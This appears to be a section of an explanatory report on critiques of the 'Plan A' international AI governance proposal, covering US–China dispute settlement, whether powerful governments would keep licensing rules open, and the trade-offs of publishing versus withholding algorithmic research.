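### Who decides what is allowed

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, approved of publishing research but objected that *Plan A* has no procedure for settling disputes between countries. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to American companies. In general, countries ban a practice if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

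The critic argued that an agreement should leave the parties less to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. This matters more under *Plan A* because the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's AI computing if the deal broke down. Neither would want to accept that danger without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes. The critic also doubted that they could agree on a procedure later, since a rule that suited one would tend not to suit the other, and neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote.

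The critique made two other objections. China might not want such an intrusive deal, because it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in many other industries. And governments would have physical access to most of what people ask AI systems, with weak privacy guarantees.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thought publishing research and handling disputes case by case would still be a significant improvement on the present. He added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. He expected surveillance to be worse under most alternatives, and said *Plan A* would still work reasonably well with more private use and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models.

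The reply is fair if the alternative is no agreement, but it does not help a company that wants to know whether it may train a model. A Brazilian developer could follow every published rule and still have its method banned in a phone call between two presidents. A licensing body with a written standard and a right of appeal would partly solve this problem, but it would not settle who writes the standard.

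#### Would the people in charge keep the plan open?

A commenter argued that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar version that gives the power to whoever carries it out. If companies and governments can choose between the two, they will always prefer the version that benefits them. The commenter gave *Plan A* without its privacy rules as an example of such a version, and thought only a halt to frontier development could avoid the problem.

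Kokotajlo answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control would be much less bad than one dictator. The commenter's "always" is also too strong, because the United States and China might each prefer a strong Japanese or French developer to another in the rival's camp. Some other countries have leverage too, since the agreement would eventually need every country that controls an important part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, could insist on an open standard, while a country without that kind of leverage, such as Kenya, could not do so alone.

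The argument is still a good test for the rules above, because they would all depend on governments that might later want to drop them.

| Rule | How powerful members could undo it | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of licenses | No need, since it already favors incumbents | It would last, but keep newcomers out |
| Open standard with a right of appeal | Rewrite the standard or ignore the court | Fairly well if other states can block changes |
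| Expiring licenses | Make renewal automatic | Fairly well if renewal and entry use one test |
| Compliance aid and levies | Stop paying | Badly, unless members pay several years in advance |
| Equal access for foreigners | Claim a national security exception | Badly, unless a usable copy is already abroad |
| Seats with a blocking vote | Bypass the body or leave the treaty | Better than advisory seats |
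| Published research | Stop publishing | Old methods stay public, but lose value quickly |

The most durable rules either give outsiders something before a dispute starts or make incumbents' restrictions hurt the incumbents too. The strongest combination seems to be expiring licenses under one standard, with appeals and a blocking vote for states without a licensee. Even these rules would fail if the United States and China both withdrew. Promises of future money or access are much weaker, as the 1994 seabed agreement showed.

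### Openness and the spread of dangerous capability

Giving outsiders something that nobody can take back is harder to defend when it might be dangerous. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter feared that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centers nearly useless. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Another commenter worried that published techniques could make existing open-weight models much more dangerous, since anyone who had already downloaded a model could apply them.

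Keeping the efficient method secret has problems too. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the first commenter proposed, both governments would learn the method and could use it secretly. Withholding it from everyone else would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe.

*Plan A*'s authors considered two more secretive systems. They admit that they are not security experts and that their estimates are very rough:

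| System | Share of algorithmic progress likely to leak |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% |
| Keep research on site, but let researchers come and go | 47% |
| Keep researchers on site and cut off their communications | 14% |

If these estimates are even roughly right, moderate secrecy is not worth adopting. About 70 percent of what would leak under full publication would still leak, mostly through researchers' memories, while honest newcomers would lose their legal access to it. Stopping most leaks would require confining researchers to a data center. Few researchers would accept that, and it would keep out nearly everyone else.

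The case for publication is strongest if dangerous AI continues to need large data centers that inspectors can find. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were built with modest computation, which is not very reassuring, because each further improvement in algorithms lets small, hidden projects build more capable systems. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *Plan A*, has conceded that regulation must account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress, because publication will not slow it enough.

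That would be a lot of work for regulators. One critic in the same discussion imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to understand a vague Indian research paper while complaints about other countries' models piled up. In this scenario, companies in Europe and the United States had copied the method by the time the agency acted. The critic doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and trusted governments more to control chips and factories, which are physical.

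A licensing body could take a narrower approach by publishing safety tests and ordinary training methods at once. If a method promised a large gain in efficiency, the body could first test it on existing open-weight models. If the method made those models much more dangerous, the body could limit it to licensees, including new ones, under the same security rules. Some secrets would still leak, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of their most profitable methods. The body would need its own researchers and computing to check those claims, and a deadline for publishing each method or justifying its secrecy.
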